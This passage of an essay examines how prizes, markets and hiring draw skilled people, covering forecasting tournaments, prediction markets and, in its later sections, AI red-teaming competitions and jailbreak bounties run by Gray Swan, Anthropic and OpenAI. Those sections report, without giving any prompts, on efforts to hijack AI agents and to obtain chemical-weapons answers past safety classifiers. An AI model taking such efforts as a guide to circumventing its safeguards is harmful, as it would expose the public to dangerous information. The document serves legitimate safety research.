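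Real contestants do this too. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a site that runs data-science competitions. He modeled both the games and what the other contestants were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Some of the skill this took went into predicting his rivals' entries rather than basketball.

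The incentive also depends on a contestant's position. Someone who is slightly behind near the end has a reason to gamble, while the leader has a reason to play safe. When MacKay was leading in York with a few matches to go, he switched to more cautious probabilities than the calculations had produced. A tournament can avoid this by collecting all the forecasts in advance, but then contestants can't update them in response to news.

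Prizes also discourage people from sharing what they know. The organisers of a tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize, held on the forecasting website Metaculus, eventually required participants to publish at least three comments in each round. One of the site's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that they had been commenting less, especially in tournaments with prize money, because it was better for them not to share. The Good Judgment Project scored its teams collectively, which gave teammates a reason to help each other, and working together was one of the things that improved its forecasts.

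A badly designed scoring rule can even select the wrong people. Good Judgment Open, a public website where Good Judgment recruits new superforecasters, used a rule that gave early forecasts too much weight if a question closed sooner than planned. Sempere and Lawsen describe an event that has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, on a question that otherwise stays open for a year. The first two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% would therefore get the best expected score by forecasting 74%.

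Exaggeration doesn't always harm the sponsor. The average of many honest forecasts tends to be too cautious, and Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate. But a sponsor can correct for caution statistically, as the Good Judgment Project did, and this correction works better if the forecasts are honest. Honest forecasts also make it easier to tell who is skilled.

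### A lottery instead of a ranking

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone decide who wins the prize. Their solution is to add chance. Each contestant gets a number of lottery tickets that depends on their score, and the sponsor draws the winner. For a single event with n contestants,

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

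Each forecast scores 1 − (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is better. Every contestant starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls depending on how their score compares with the others'. Contestants can't influence each other's scores, so they can improve their chance of winning only by improving their own expected score, which they do by reporting the probability they actually believe.

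If Anna says 80%, her chance of winning the lottery is 48.5% if the event happens and 58.5% if it doesn't. Weighted by her own beliefs, that averages 50.5%. If she says 95%, her chances are 50.4% and 45.4%, which average 49.4%. Exaggerating now lowers her chance of winning by about one percentage point, whereas before it raised it by 60.

The drawback is that skill also adds little to a contestant's expected winnings. Even a contestant who is completely right when everyone else is completely wrong has only a 2/n chance of winning. With 100 contestants and a $10,000 prize, the best possible forecast is worth $200 on average and an average one is worth $100. Experts motivated by money would have little reason to enter or, if they did, to work hard. Sempere raises the same problem with lotteries in general, warning that people may just copy the crowd's forecast if the rewards are too flat, but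 will again gain from exaggerating if the rewards depend too heavily on finishing near the top.

Witkowski and colleagues propose a second version for contests with many unrelated events. The sponsor holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. This rewards skill more while keeping forecasts honest, but only if forecasters can learn nothing about one event from the outcome of another. Questions about world politics often don't meet this condition.

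Paying everyone in proportion to their score would also keep forecasters honest, without a lottery. Witkowski and colleagues note that sponsors rarely do it, partly because a single large prize attracts more attention and involves fewer payments. Netflix would have got much less publicity for its film-recommendation contest if it had split the $1 million prize into thousands of small cheques.

### Open prizes and hired forecasters at Metaculus

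Metaculus runs tournaments in which anyone can enter a bot, a program that uses AI models to make forecasts, and compete for prize money. For comparison, it also hires ten "Pro Forecasters", chosen for their excellent records and clear explanations of their reasoning, to answer some of the same questions. The bots can't see these experts' forecasts.

Metaculus compares the combined forecast of the ten best bots with that of the ten Pros. A score of zero means they were equally accurate, and a negative score means the bots were less accurate. To keep the comparison fair, Metaculus chooses the ten bots by their results on the questions that the Pros did not answer.

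| | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize pool | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Bots from outside Metaculus | 54 | 111 |
| Questions compared with Pros | 93 | 99 |
| Bot team's score | −20.0 | −1.25 |
| 95% interval | −28.6 to −11.4 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Pros who beat every bot | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

According to Metaculus, the three best outside entrants in the 2025 tournament were students or hobbyists, who finished just ahead of the start-ups and other companies. The prize pool came to about $556 per outside bot, which matters much more to a student than to a company. But companies entered too, perhaps for publicity or to test their products, so the result is better evidence of how easily an amateur could compete than of whom the money attracted.

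These results don't show that hiring finds better forecasters than prizes do, because the prizes went to people who build bots, and their own forecasting ability wasn't tested. The Pros also had two days for each question in 2025 and could discuss it among themselves, while each question was open to the bots for only two hours. A direct test would offer one group of human forecasters a prize, hire another, and give both the same questions and the same time to answer them.

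By spring 2026, the gap had almost closed. The remaining difference was too small to rule out luck, although nine of the ten Pros still outscored every individual bot. The larger prize pool does not easily explain the narrowing, because the number of outside bots had doubled and the average prize money available per bot had fallen to about $450.

Better AI models are a more likely cause. Metaculus enters its own bots, which can't win prizes and run different models with nearly the same short instructions. In the 2025 tournament, the bot using o3, then a leading OpenAI model, came second overall. Another, using the older GPT-4o, had fallen from 4th place to 82nd in under a year, partly because the number of entrants grew. In spring 2026, the best of these bots used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and scored 11.3 against the others, compared with 8.5 for the o3 bot. That difference could be luck, but newer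 models had been overtaking older ones since the tournaments began.

Access to good models can also depend on money. Metaculus found that few entrants in 2025 used o3, apparently because of its cost, although few asked for it when Metaculus offered free credits. A sponsor might therefore get better entries by paying for contestants' computing than by adding the same amount to the prize.

The outside bot-makers' own work also mattered. Metaculus reported that in spring 2026, for the first time, none of its simple bots reached the top ten. The winning bot ran several kinds of research in parallel before making a forecast, according to its maker. In a survey of 39 developers after the autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus had already found that what people build around a model makes a much larger difference when everyone is using a leading one. So better models may explain why the whole field caught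 up with the Pros, while the bot-makers' skill increasingly decided who won.

The larger prize pool may have attracted some of those skilled builders, but they may also have come because better models made the project more interesting, or they may have learned from earlier rounds. Whatever the reason, selecting the best entries mattered. In spring 2026, combinations of two to ten of the best bots scored around −2 against the Pros, and adding weaker bots made the result clearly worse. As with the superforecasters, the sponsor got the best forecasts by attracting a large field and using only the best entrants.

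## Prediction markets and the traders who set prices

A tournament sponsor has to find out who the best forecasters are before relying on them. In a prediction market, people who think the price is wrong bet against it, and the price moves furthest towards the estimates of those who bet the most. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) points out that the operator doesn't need to know which traders are well informed.

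The usual contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 50 cents implies a 50% chance. For a trader who knows the true probability,

expected profit = stake × (true probability − price) / price

If the true probability is 60% and the price is 50 cents, a $1,000 stake earns $200 on average and a $50,000 stake earns $10,000. The sponsor of a bounty offers everyone the same sum, but a trader's reward grows with the quality of their information and the amount others will bet against them. The expected profit on each additional share shrinks as the trader buys, because buying pushes the price up towards 60 cents.

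Traders who know less than the price already reflects can expect to lose money, whereas an inaccurate forecaster in the Good Judgment Project still received $150 and an unsuccessful bug hunter loses only time. These traders' losses in effect fund the profits of skilled traders. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* describes the theory that without people who trade for reasons other than information, informed trading would earn less, so prices would reflect less information.

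### Separating skill from luck

Polymarket, a betting site that uses cryptocurrency, records every trade on a public blockchain. Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung used these records in *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), which covers 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. They classed 3.14% of accounts as skilled and concluded that this minority, not the wider crowd, makes Polymarket's prices accurate.

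To avoid mistaking one lucky bet for skill, the researchers simulated an account's trades with the same markets, timing and amounts, but chose the direction of each trade by a coin flip (TradeBytes, 2026). They ran 10,000 of these simulations and compared the account's real profit with the simulated profits, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Suppose one trader makes a $1,000 profit from a single $1,000 bet at 50 cents, which a coin flip would match half the time. Another trader makes the same profit by placing 20 bets of $100 at the same price and winning 15. Coin flips would do that well only about 2% of the time, so the second trader is much more likely to be skilled. Only 12% of Polymarket's top earners passed the test for skill.

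With so many accounts, though, some will pass by luck. If 1% of pure guessers passed a test, it would label about 17,000 of 1.72 million guessers as skilled. Later results are better evidence of skill. Of the accounts classed as skilled in one period, 44% still qualified on later trades, compared with about 10% for mutual funds. About 60% of the accounts that had merely been lucky went on to lose money, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the ‘Wisdom of Crowds’ on Polymarket*.

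The comparison with coin flips may also overstate skill when a trader's bets depend on each other. Someone who bought Trump contracts in 50 markets in 2024 was making close to one bet, but 50 separate coin flips would almost never match their results.

According to LeCompte in *Wisdom of a Few?*, just over 30% of the profit went to skilled traders and market makers, the roughly 0.1% of accounts that post standing offers to buy and sell. Yet the top 1% of profitable users take 76.5% of profits, according to an estimate cited in *Whether Is Not When* (2026). Many of the largest rewards on Polymarket must therefore have gone to people whose success the test could not distinguish from luck.

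### What the skilled traders are good at

The skilled 3.14% of the 1.72 million accounts comes to about 54,000, far more than the few dozen superforecasters the Good Judgment Project selected each year. One person can run several accounts, and Digital Today reports that the trades covered 210,322 markets, so any one market may have had only a few skilled traders. Even so, Polymarket seems to attract many people who can beat a coin flip, though we can't tell from the study how many of them could compete with a superforecaster.

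According to crypto.news, the 67% of accounts classed as unlucky or unskilled losers absorbed all the losses. These accounts may add little information to the price, but their losses may be the reason informed traders take part.

Profit is also an imperfect measure of forecasting skill. Joshua Della Vedova's research, described in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, found that more accurate traders were not more profitable, because they tended to buy after the price already reflected what they knew. Traders made money mainly by trading early and waiting for a good price. Gómez-Cram and colleagues similarly found that skilled accounts tended to react first to news. A market may therefore reward speed more than the careful judgment that a tournament measures.

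Some of the apparent skill may be inside information. Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged 1,950 accounts that were opened shortly before an event and inactive after it. Per dollar traded, these accounts moved prices seven to twelve times as much as skilled traders did, but they concentrated on too few events to explain the whole site's accuracy. An insider who trades regularly from an old account would not fit this pattern and could be mistaken for a skilled trader.

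Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, which presents research by Mitts and Ofir, describes six new accounts that made about $1.2 million by betting ahead of a strike on Iran. Polymarket and its American competitor Kalshi have since announced bans on insiders. BlockEden.xyz's *The Paradox at the Heart of Prediction Markets* (2026) reports the economist Robin Hanson's objection that insiders have the most accurate information and that accurate prices are the point of these markets. Hanson may be right about prices, but an insider's profit reflects access to private information, so it is poor evidence that money attracts skill.

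Traders can beat paid professionals at forecasting company earnings. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, one of the four researchers describes a separate paper in which markets forecast 78% of outcomes correctly a day before the announcements, against 62% for Wall Street analysts. The analysts may have made their forecasts earlier, which could explain part of the gap.

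### Who traded on Kalshi in 2024

Before the 2024 American presidential election, critics argued that prediction markets favoured Donald Trump because young men dominated them. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, tested this with anonymised records from Kalshi, which opened its election markets a month before the vote. The critics were right about who was trading, since 86% of the traders were men and half were under 30. But the prices were more accurate than the main forecasts based on polls.

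Most of those traders hardly affected the price, because a very small group did most of the trading.

| Trades made | Share of traders | Share of money traded | Return per dollar traded | Share of presidential bets on Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% | 27% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% | 56% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% | 59% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% | 68% |
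| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% | 64% |

The top 0.2% comes to a few hundred people. Crane and Strumpf had no record of how anyone voted, so they used the vote in each trader's home area as a proxy. Among people with ten or fewer trades, those from areas that voted ten percentage points more Republican put about five points more of their money on Republican candidates. Among people with more than 100 trades, Crane and Strumpf detected no link once they gave larger traders more weight. These frequent traders seem to have bet on the result or price movement they expected, regardless of who they wanted to win.

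The busiest traders were not necessarily the best forecasters. Crane and Strumpf warn that people who lose their first bet may stop trading, and that about half the difference in returns came from which candidate people backed. Most of the heavy trading came from accounts that bet on both sides and paid roughly fair prices. Pew Research Center found that the typical Polymarket user with at least 1,000 trades in six weeks lost around $140.

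Kalshi's prices also closely tracked those on Polymarket and the British betting sites. A trader who buys wherever the price is lower can keep prices accurate without knowing anything about elections. Kalshi's prices may therefore have depended partly on the skill of people trading on other sites.

The markets with the least money did worst. Kalshi's contracts on 24 seats in the House of Representatives attracted $236,000 in total, about $10,000 each. The polling site FiveThirtyEight forecast these races better, with an average Brier score of 0.192 against Kalshi's 0.241. (Crane and Strumpf leave out the doubling in the formula given earlier, so their scores run from 0 to 1.) A $10,000 market offers little profit to someone who would have to study a district for days. But these contracts traded for only six days, so Kalshi's worse score may just be chance.

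### What a limit on stakes does

PredictIt, a smaller American market, is the closest example of a change in the size of the reward. In both 2016 and 2024, each trader could invest at most $850 in a contract. At a price of 50 cents and a true probability of 60%, that stake earns $170 on average before fees. An expert whose time is worth $150 an hour would lose money on average by researching the question for much more than an hour. Someone who already knew the answer would still bet, and someone with quick methods could spread small bets over many contracts, but the limit removes most of the reward for studying one question in depth.

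PredictIt's betting cap also prevents informed traders from outweighing everyone else. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats put 36%. Crane and Strumpf argue that the cap kept profit-seeking traders from betting enough to correct this kind of partisan betting. In the last month of the 2024 campaign, PredictIt's average score in the presidential race was 0.219, which was worse than the 0.166 to 0.185 of markets without such a cap but better than the 0.241 to 0.252 of the polling models.

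The comparison is much weaker than it looks, because all these scores depend on one result. Trump's average chance was 53% on PredictIt and 57% on Kalshi, and constant forecasts at those levels would score 0.221 and 0.185 when he won. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how strongly each market favoured the winner. If Kamala Harris had won, the same forecasts would have scored 0.281 for PredictIt and 0.325 for Kalshi, and PredictIt, the capped market, would have looked better.

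Nobody assigned traders to PredictIt or Kalshi at random, either, and the sites attracted different people and charged different fees. In *Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets*, Stershic and Gujral find that PredictIt's contracts were chronically mispriced compared with those on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university-run exchange, and they discuss PredictIt's limits and its fees on profits. Crane and Strumpf report that Iowa's limit is even tighter, at $500 in total, so a low cap can't fully explain the mispricing.

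Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, ranked the sites in the opposite order. Across more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign, 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. The sites listed different questions, though, and PredictIt's may have been easier. When Crane and Strumpf compared the same contests on the same days, Kalshi was only slightly ahead, with scores of 0.182 against 0.193 in two closely fought states and 0.117 against 0.119 in two Senate races.

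A change in PredictIt's own limit would make a better test. According to PredictStreet (2026), the cap had risen to $3,500 by January 2026. Researchers could compare the site's traders and prices before and after the rise, much as they did with Google's bug bounty, to see whether people with good records began to trade more or new ones joined.

### Real money and play money

Some markets use play money, so people trade with points and compete for status. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared play-money and real-money markets in an online experiment to see how much accuracy real money adds. According to *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), play money forecast sports about as well as real money did. It also cites later research in which real money did better on other kinds of event. Manifold, a popular play-money site, is well calibrated, meaning that events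 it prices at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

One possible reason is that people can build up a large stock of points only by predicting well, whereas anyone with savings can place a large bet in a real-money market. Sport also suits unpaid forecasters, because fans follow it for pleasure and most of the information is public. Real money should matter more when finding the answer takes tedious work. The comparisons can't separate the effect of money from differences in who signs up, since people who choose a gambling site may differ from those who choose a game.

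Play money works less well when few informed people care about the question. *Crowds Believe in You* found that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, and notes that a bias can persist if few informed traders bet against it. Traders are unlikely to do serious research on a stranger's plan to run a marathon, whether the reward is points or a few dollars.

### Paying for informed trades

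Real-money markets have the same problem with questions that are more important but less entertaining. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) estimates that sport accounts for about 90% of the money traded on Kalshi. When Kalshi launched in 2021, it offered weekly markets on Covid cases and vaccinations, which averaged only $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one of them put the chance of German cases passing a threshold at 3%, and cases then passed it.

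Asterisk found that prediction markets with more trading were more accurate only if they lasted at least 90 days. The article suggests that popular short-lived topics may attract badly informed bettors first, and that experts need time to start trading.

A sponsor who wants an answer can supply the money that the losing bettors would otherwise provide. In a method designed by Hanson, an automated market maker always offers to trade, and the sponsor covers its losses. A trader who moves the price from p to r gains

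b × ln(r / p) if the event happens

b × ln((1 − r) / (1 − p)) if it doesn't

where b is a sum the sponsor chooses and ln is the natural logarithm. A negative result is a loss. If the price starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, or about 0.69b.

The expert described earlier would give up $6,000 of paid work to spend 40 hours on a problem. If the research would leave the expert 80% sure of the answer, and that confidence is well calibrated, moving the price from 50% to 80% earns 0.193b on average. To cover the expert's time, b must therefore be about $31,000. The sponsor could lose up to about $21,600 but expects to pay the expert $6,000.

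This subsidy is harder for novices to exploit than a payment for taking part. Someone who moves the price from 50% to 60% on a worthless hunch loses about $640 on average. As with a bounty, however, most of the money goes to whoever acts first. If another trader has already moved the price to 70%, the expert's research is worth only about $800, so an expert who expects well-informed rivals may not start the research.

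In a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, Atanasov and colleagues compared this kind of market maker with an ordinary market, in which people trade directly with each other. The market maker produced more accurate prices. That supports the design but doesn't show that a larger subsidy attracts more skilled people. A trial could test this by varying b at random across similar questions and recording which traders with good past results chose to enter.

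A subsidy also doesn't remove the need for capital. The expert in the example would gain $6,000 on average, but would lose about $28,500 if the 80% forecast turned out wrong. A brilliant student probably couldn't afford that risk, though a trading firm could take it many times.

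## Who entered AI red-teaming competitions and jailbreak bounties

Anyone with a computer and some spare time can enter a typical AI red-teaming competition, whereas prediction markets favour traders who have money to risk. In *NEW*, Yanni announced HackAPrompt 2.0, a competition with over $100,000 in prizes, and told readers they could win without experience in AI or security.

Competitions like this one pay for many small successes, so they leave a much better record of their entrants' skill than a bounty for a universal jailbreak, which might go unclaimed.

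### Competitions that anyone could enter

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran what was then the largest public test of AI agents (models that can act through software tools). The UK government's AI Security Institute was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed. Entrants tried to make 22 models misbehave in 44 specified ways. Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded. It awarded $171,800 to 161 of the "thousands" of participants.

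Since "thousands" must mean at least 2,000, no more than about 8% of entrants won anything, and the average entrant won at most $86. The ten people with the most breaks each won between $2,555 and $9,262 in total. Only $10,000 of their combined winnings of roughly $53,700 was for their final ranking, and the person in fourth place won the most. Gray Swan also paid people for finding lots of breaks, for being the first to break a particular model in a particular way, and for noticing models that refused harmless requests. It released the tasks in four waves, so the prizes for being first favoured people who could start as soon as a wave opened, which is easier for a student than for a senior engineer with clients.

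The top five all finished with 924 breaks, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. Since 924 is 44 times 21, they had probably completed every task on every model that counted towards the ranking. If so, even a much better attacker could not have scored higher. Gray Swan called the leaders "some of the top AI red-teamers in the world". They may well be, but we can't tell from the competition how they compare with people who didn't enter.

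Persistence could also make up for a lack of skill, since entrants could keep trying. They needed an average of 29 attempts for each break, from 15 against the weakest model to 68 against the strongest.

Gray Swan later ran a competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped to analyse the data, reported in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that they succeeded against every model. It also found that attacks developed against the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, while the reverse was not true. Breaking one robust model is therefore better evidence of skill than breaking several weak ones.

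OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge on Kaggle attracted many more people, over 5,900 according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). MCML, a German research centre, was celebrating a team led by one of its junior members, Shuo Chen, which finished in the top 20 out of just over 600. The ranking probably counted each team once, so more than 600 people may have submitted something. Even so, many of the 5,900 probably signed up but submitted nothing.

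HackAPrompt 2.0 split its money into many small prizes. It set aside $30,000 to share among successful jailbreaks, $40,000 for the shortest ones at $500 each, and $30,000 for the funniest and most unusual. If entrants submitted 3,000 successful jailbreaks, the first pool would pay $10 for each. A consultant wouldn't give up paid work for that, but it might encourage a beginner. Theory also predicts that splitting a prize mostly helps weaker entrants.

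According to Yanni, many winners of the first HackAPrompt had started with no experience of AI red-teaming. The field was so new that hardly anybody had experience, so the lack of it was weak evidence that a person was unskilled.

Public AI red-teaming events date back to at least 2023, when the hacking convention DEF CON hosted one in Las Vegas. A researcher at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has described winning a prize at the second event, a year later. The organisers offered bounties for showing that a language model had flaws its documentation did not mention. The researcher had gone to the convention to learn about red-teaming, so the bounties were probably not the main reason for attending.

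The bounties affected how hard the researcher worked. When the judges replied that a report was close to earning a higher bounty but needed more examples, the researcher produced them, and described the motivation as "both monetary and interpersonal". The finished report won the grand prize for the best single submission. The researcher attributed the win to understanding what kind of flaw the organisers wanted, how language models behave and how their mistakes can hurt people, none of which required a background in hacking.

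Prizes can also reach people whom a single ranking would miss. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a competition that a Singaporean government agency ran for over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. In the English part, the top three won prizes, but in the regional-language part, the best entrants from each country did. A Khmer speaker could therefore win by beating only other Cambodians.

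### How much entrants differed in skill

In September 2025, HackerOne and Hack The Box, a security training company, ran a ten-day competition with 11 challenges. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses the logs, which record in unusual detail what each person could do.

Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one challenge, and Bozdemir and colleagues call only these people active. This definition leaves out anyone who tried but solved none, so the active players look more capable than entrants as a whole.

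Among the active players, 72 solved all 11 challenges and the median player solved 10, so those who solved very little were a minority. *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, a shorter account of the results by Bozdemir and Bertollo, calls the distribution of talent "bimodal", with roughly a third of players solving everything and many solving very little. "Bimodal" would better describe everyone who registered, although some of those people may never have started.

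The final challenge separated the players much better than the others. All 124 players who solved at least ten challenges attempted it, and 73 succeeded. Of the 93 who solved fewer than ten, 46 attempted it and one succeeded. The introductory challenge would not have separated these two groups, because 98% of active players solved it.

The final would have had to be harder to rank the 72 people who solved everything, just as the agent challenge needed harder tasks to separate its top five.

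### Anthropic's invited round and its public week

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic announced a bounty of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. The safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' questions and the model's answers. Entrants had to use a single method to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

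*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement. They included university professors, professional red-teamers and keen newcomers. Fewer than half of those invited, about 183, became active, which meant sending at least 15 requests and running into the safeguards at least three times.

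The active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task and submitted 113 reports, none of which contained a universal jailbreak. One seemed to, but Anthropic traced the result to its own mistake in setting up the test. In nine reports, participants got answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

Anthropic paid for partial successes, so the programme cost $95,000 even though nobody earned the top reward. That total includes almost $3,000 for answering surveys. It works out to about $20 per hour of work, or between $13 and $29 given the uncertainty about the hours, which is poor pay for professional red-teamers. The payments also gave entrants little reason to improve an answer once it was half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have led to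 more powerful attacks.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack its safeguards from 3 to 10 February 2025. This time the challenge had eight questions, all related to chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work.

Anthropic's jailbreak challenge began without a prize. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight questions answered and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Nobody got all eight answered in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be universal. Another entrant's jailbreak was a borderline case. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes all four as teams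 and gives their total reward as $55,000, including extra prizes that Anthropic added for the two who had missed the advertised ones.

The invited and public rounds almost certainly tested different versions of the safeguards, so we can't conclude from their results that opening the bounty to everyone brought in somebody better than the 183 invited people. The prototype in the invited round refused about 44% of ordinary requests to Claude, which made it impractical to release. The updated version, which Anthropic introduced on the day the public test opened, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It did about as well as the prototype in automated tests, but may have been easier for people to break.

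The task also differed in ways that helped the public. They had fewer questions on a narrower subject, and they learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while invited participants, for most of their round, could submit a report, get feedback and try once more. But the invited participants had about two months instead of a week.

The prize may have made a difference, since every success came after Anthropic announced it. But the successful entrants may also have needed several days of practice. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have had to run the same test with another group and no prize. Even knowing whether the winners had started before the prize was announced would help.

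The participant counts for the public week and the invited round aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's chart of the public week shows that 339 people passed the first question, so its total of 339 participants seems to exclude everyone who failed that question. In the invited round, a person could count as active without getting any answers from the model. The public week may have attracted many more than 339 people, some of whom may also have taken part in the invited round.

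### Universal jailbreaks found outside the bounty

In May 2025, Anthropic launched another invitation-only bounty, this time offering up to $25,000 for breaking an updated version of the safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). It started with participants from the previous year's programme and took applications from other experienced red-teamers. When the programme ended, participants moved on to a new one for Claude Opus 4.

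*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four versions of the safeguards that Anthropic tested with bounties of this kind. The first version protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Entrants found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. They found one such jailbreak for the second version, on Claude Opus 4, which took 100 hours, and none for the third or fourth.

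People in an invited programme could find universal jailbreaks. The higher reward may have helped, but their success could also be because these safeguards refused far fewer ordinary requests than the original prototype did, and because some entrants had been practising since the year before.

If a jailbreak that took 27 hours earned the full $25,000, it paid over $900 an hour, more than most consultants charge. That rate would appeal to an expert who was confident of success.

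For the third version, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000. It paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones, with a 5% bonus for each additional answer that was especially detailed. This ought to favour strong attackers over people hoping to collect several smaller payments. But entrants found serious failures at almost the same rate as before, about nine per million requests. A failure counted as serious if the entrant got answers to more than five of the eight questions. Anthropic had also changed the safeguards and half of the questions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the new rewards.

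According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty had offered up to $35,000 without uncovering this serious flaw, so an unclaimed bounty does not prove that a system has no serious flaws.

Cunningham and colleagues don't identify these experts, but they thank the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for red-teaming various versions of the system. Staff at organisations like these generally earn a salary whether or not they find anything, so unlike bounty entrants, they don't risk working unpaid.

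A larger bounty would not necessarily have attracted the experts who succeeded. They may have had better tools, more time or closer access to the system, and their employers may not have let them compete for prizes. Some bounty entrants may also have been capable of finding the same jailbreaks but given up sooner.

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that red-teamers had not yet found a universal jailbreak for the fourth version after over 1,700 hours of work and 198,000 attempts. But they had not found one for the third version during its bounty either, with nearly three times as many attempts.

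A similar difference between bounty entrants and specialists appeared when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. An external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak of the model's cybersecurity safeguards in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. This is weaker evidence than the footnote, since partial progress may not lead to a universal jailbreak and some bounty entrants may have got just as far. After withdrawing and restoring the model, Anthropic launched a HackerOne programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks but named no reward in its announcement.

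### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run bounties for jailbreaks related to biological weapons since at least July 2025, when its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened applications to attack ChatGPT agent. That autumn, its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get them with several different prompts. For that round, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers with experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk.

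In April 2026, OpenAI offered the same $25,000 for GPT-5.5 but reduced the number of questions to five. It invited a vetted list of biology red-teamers and also considered new applicants. Vetting lets OpenAI select for skill directly, so it relies less on the reward to do so. With fewer rivals, each person also has a better chance of being first. But an expert who thinks the money isn't worth the time can still ignore the invitation.

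The offer is less attractive to some of these experts because participants had to keep their prompts, the model's answers and all their findings secret. OpenAI has an obvious reason to require this, since a working jailbreak could help someone make a weapon. But secrecy removes much of the public credit that Gal-Or and colleagues treat as a substitute for cash. Chen's team could present its Kaggle entry as research, and Anthropic published the names of the people who beat its public test. An academic who broke GPT-5.5 could not have published a paper on the method, so the cash would have had to make up for that.

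On 9 July 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward in its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) to $50,000 and turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme covering GPT-5.6 and later models. GPT-5.5 stayed in scope until 27 July, so for 18 days people already in the programme could attack the same model for twice the money, which is close to a natural experiment. If they worked longer hours after the increase, that would suggest an incentive effect, although the approaching deadline might also have motivated them. If new applicants had better records than earlier ones, that would suggest a sorting effect. The announcement doesn't report participants' hours or applicants' records.

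### Comparing the programmes

Entrants and successes mean different things from one programme to the next, so the table is only a rough comparison.

| Programme | Reward | Entry | Entrants | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan agent challenge | $171,800 in prizes | Open | Thousands | 161 people won money |
| Later Gray Swan competition | – | Open | Over 400 | Every model broken |
| OpenAI's Kaggle challenge | – | Open | Over 5,900 | Over 600 ranked |
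| HackAPrompt 2.0 | Over $100,000 in prizes | Open | – | – |
| HackerOne and Hack The Box | – | Open | 504 registered, 217 active | 72 solved everything |
| Anthropic's invited round | Up to $15,000 | Vetted | 405 invited, 183 active | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public week | $10,000 and $20,000 offered, $55,000 paid | Open | 339 | 4 passed, 1 with a universal jailbreak |
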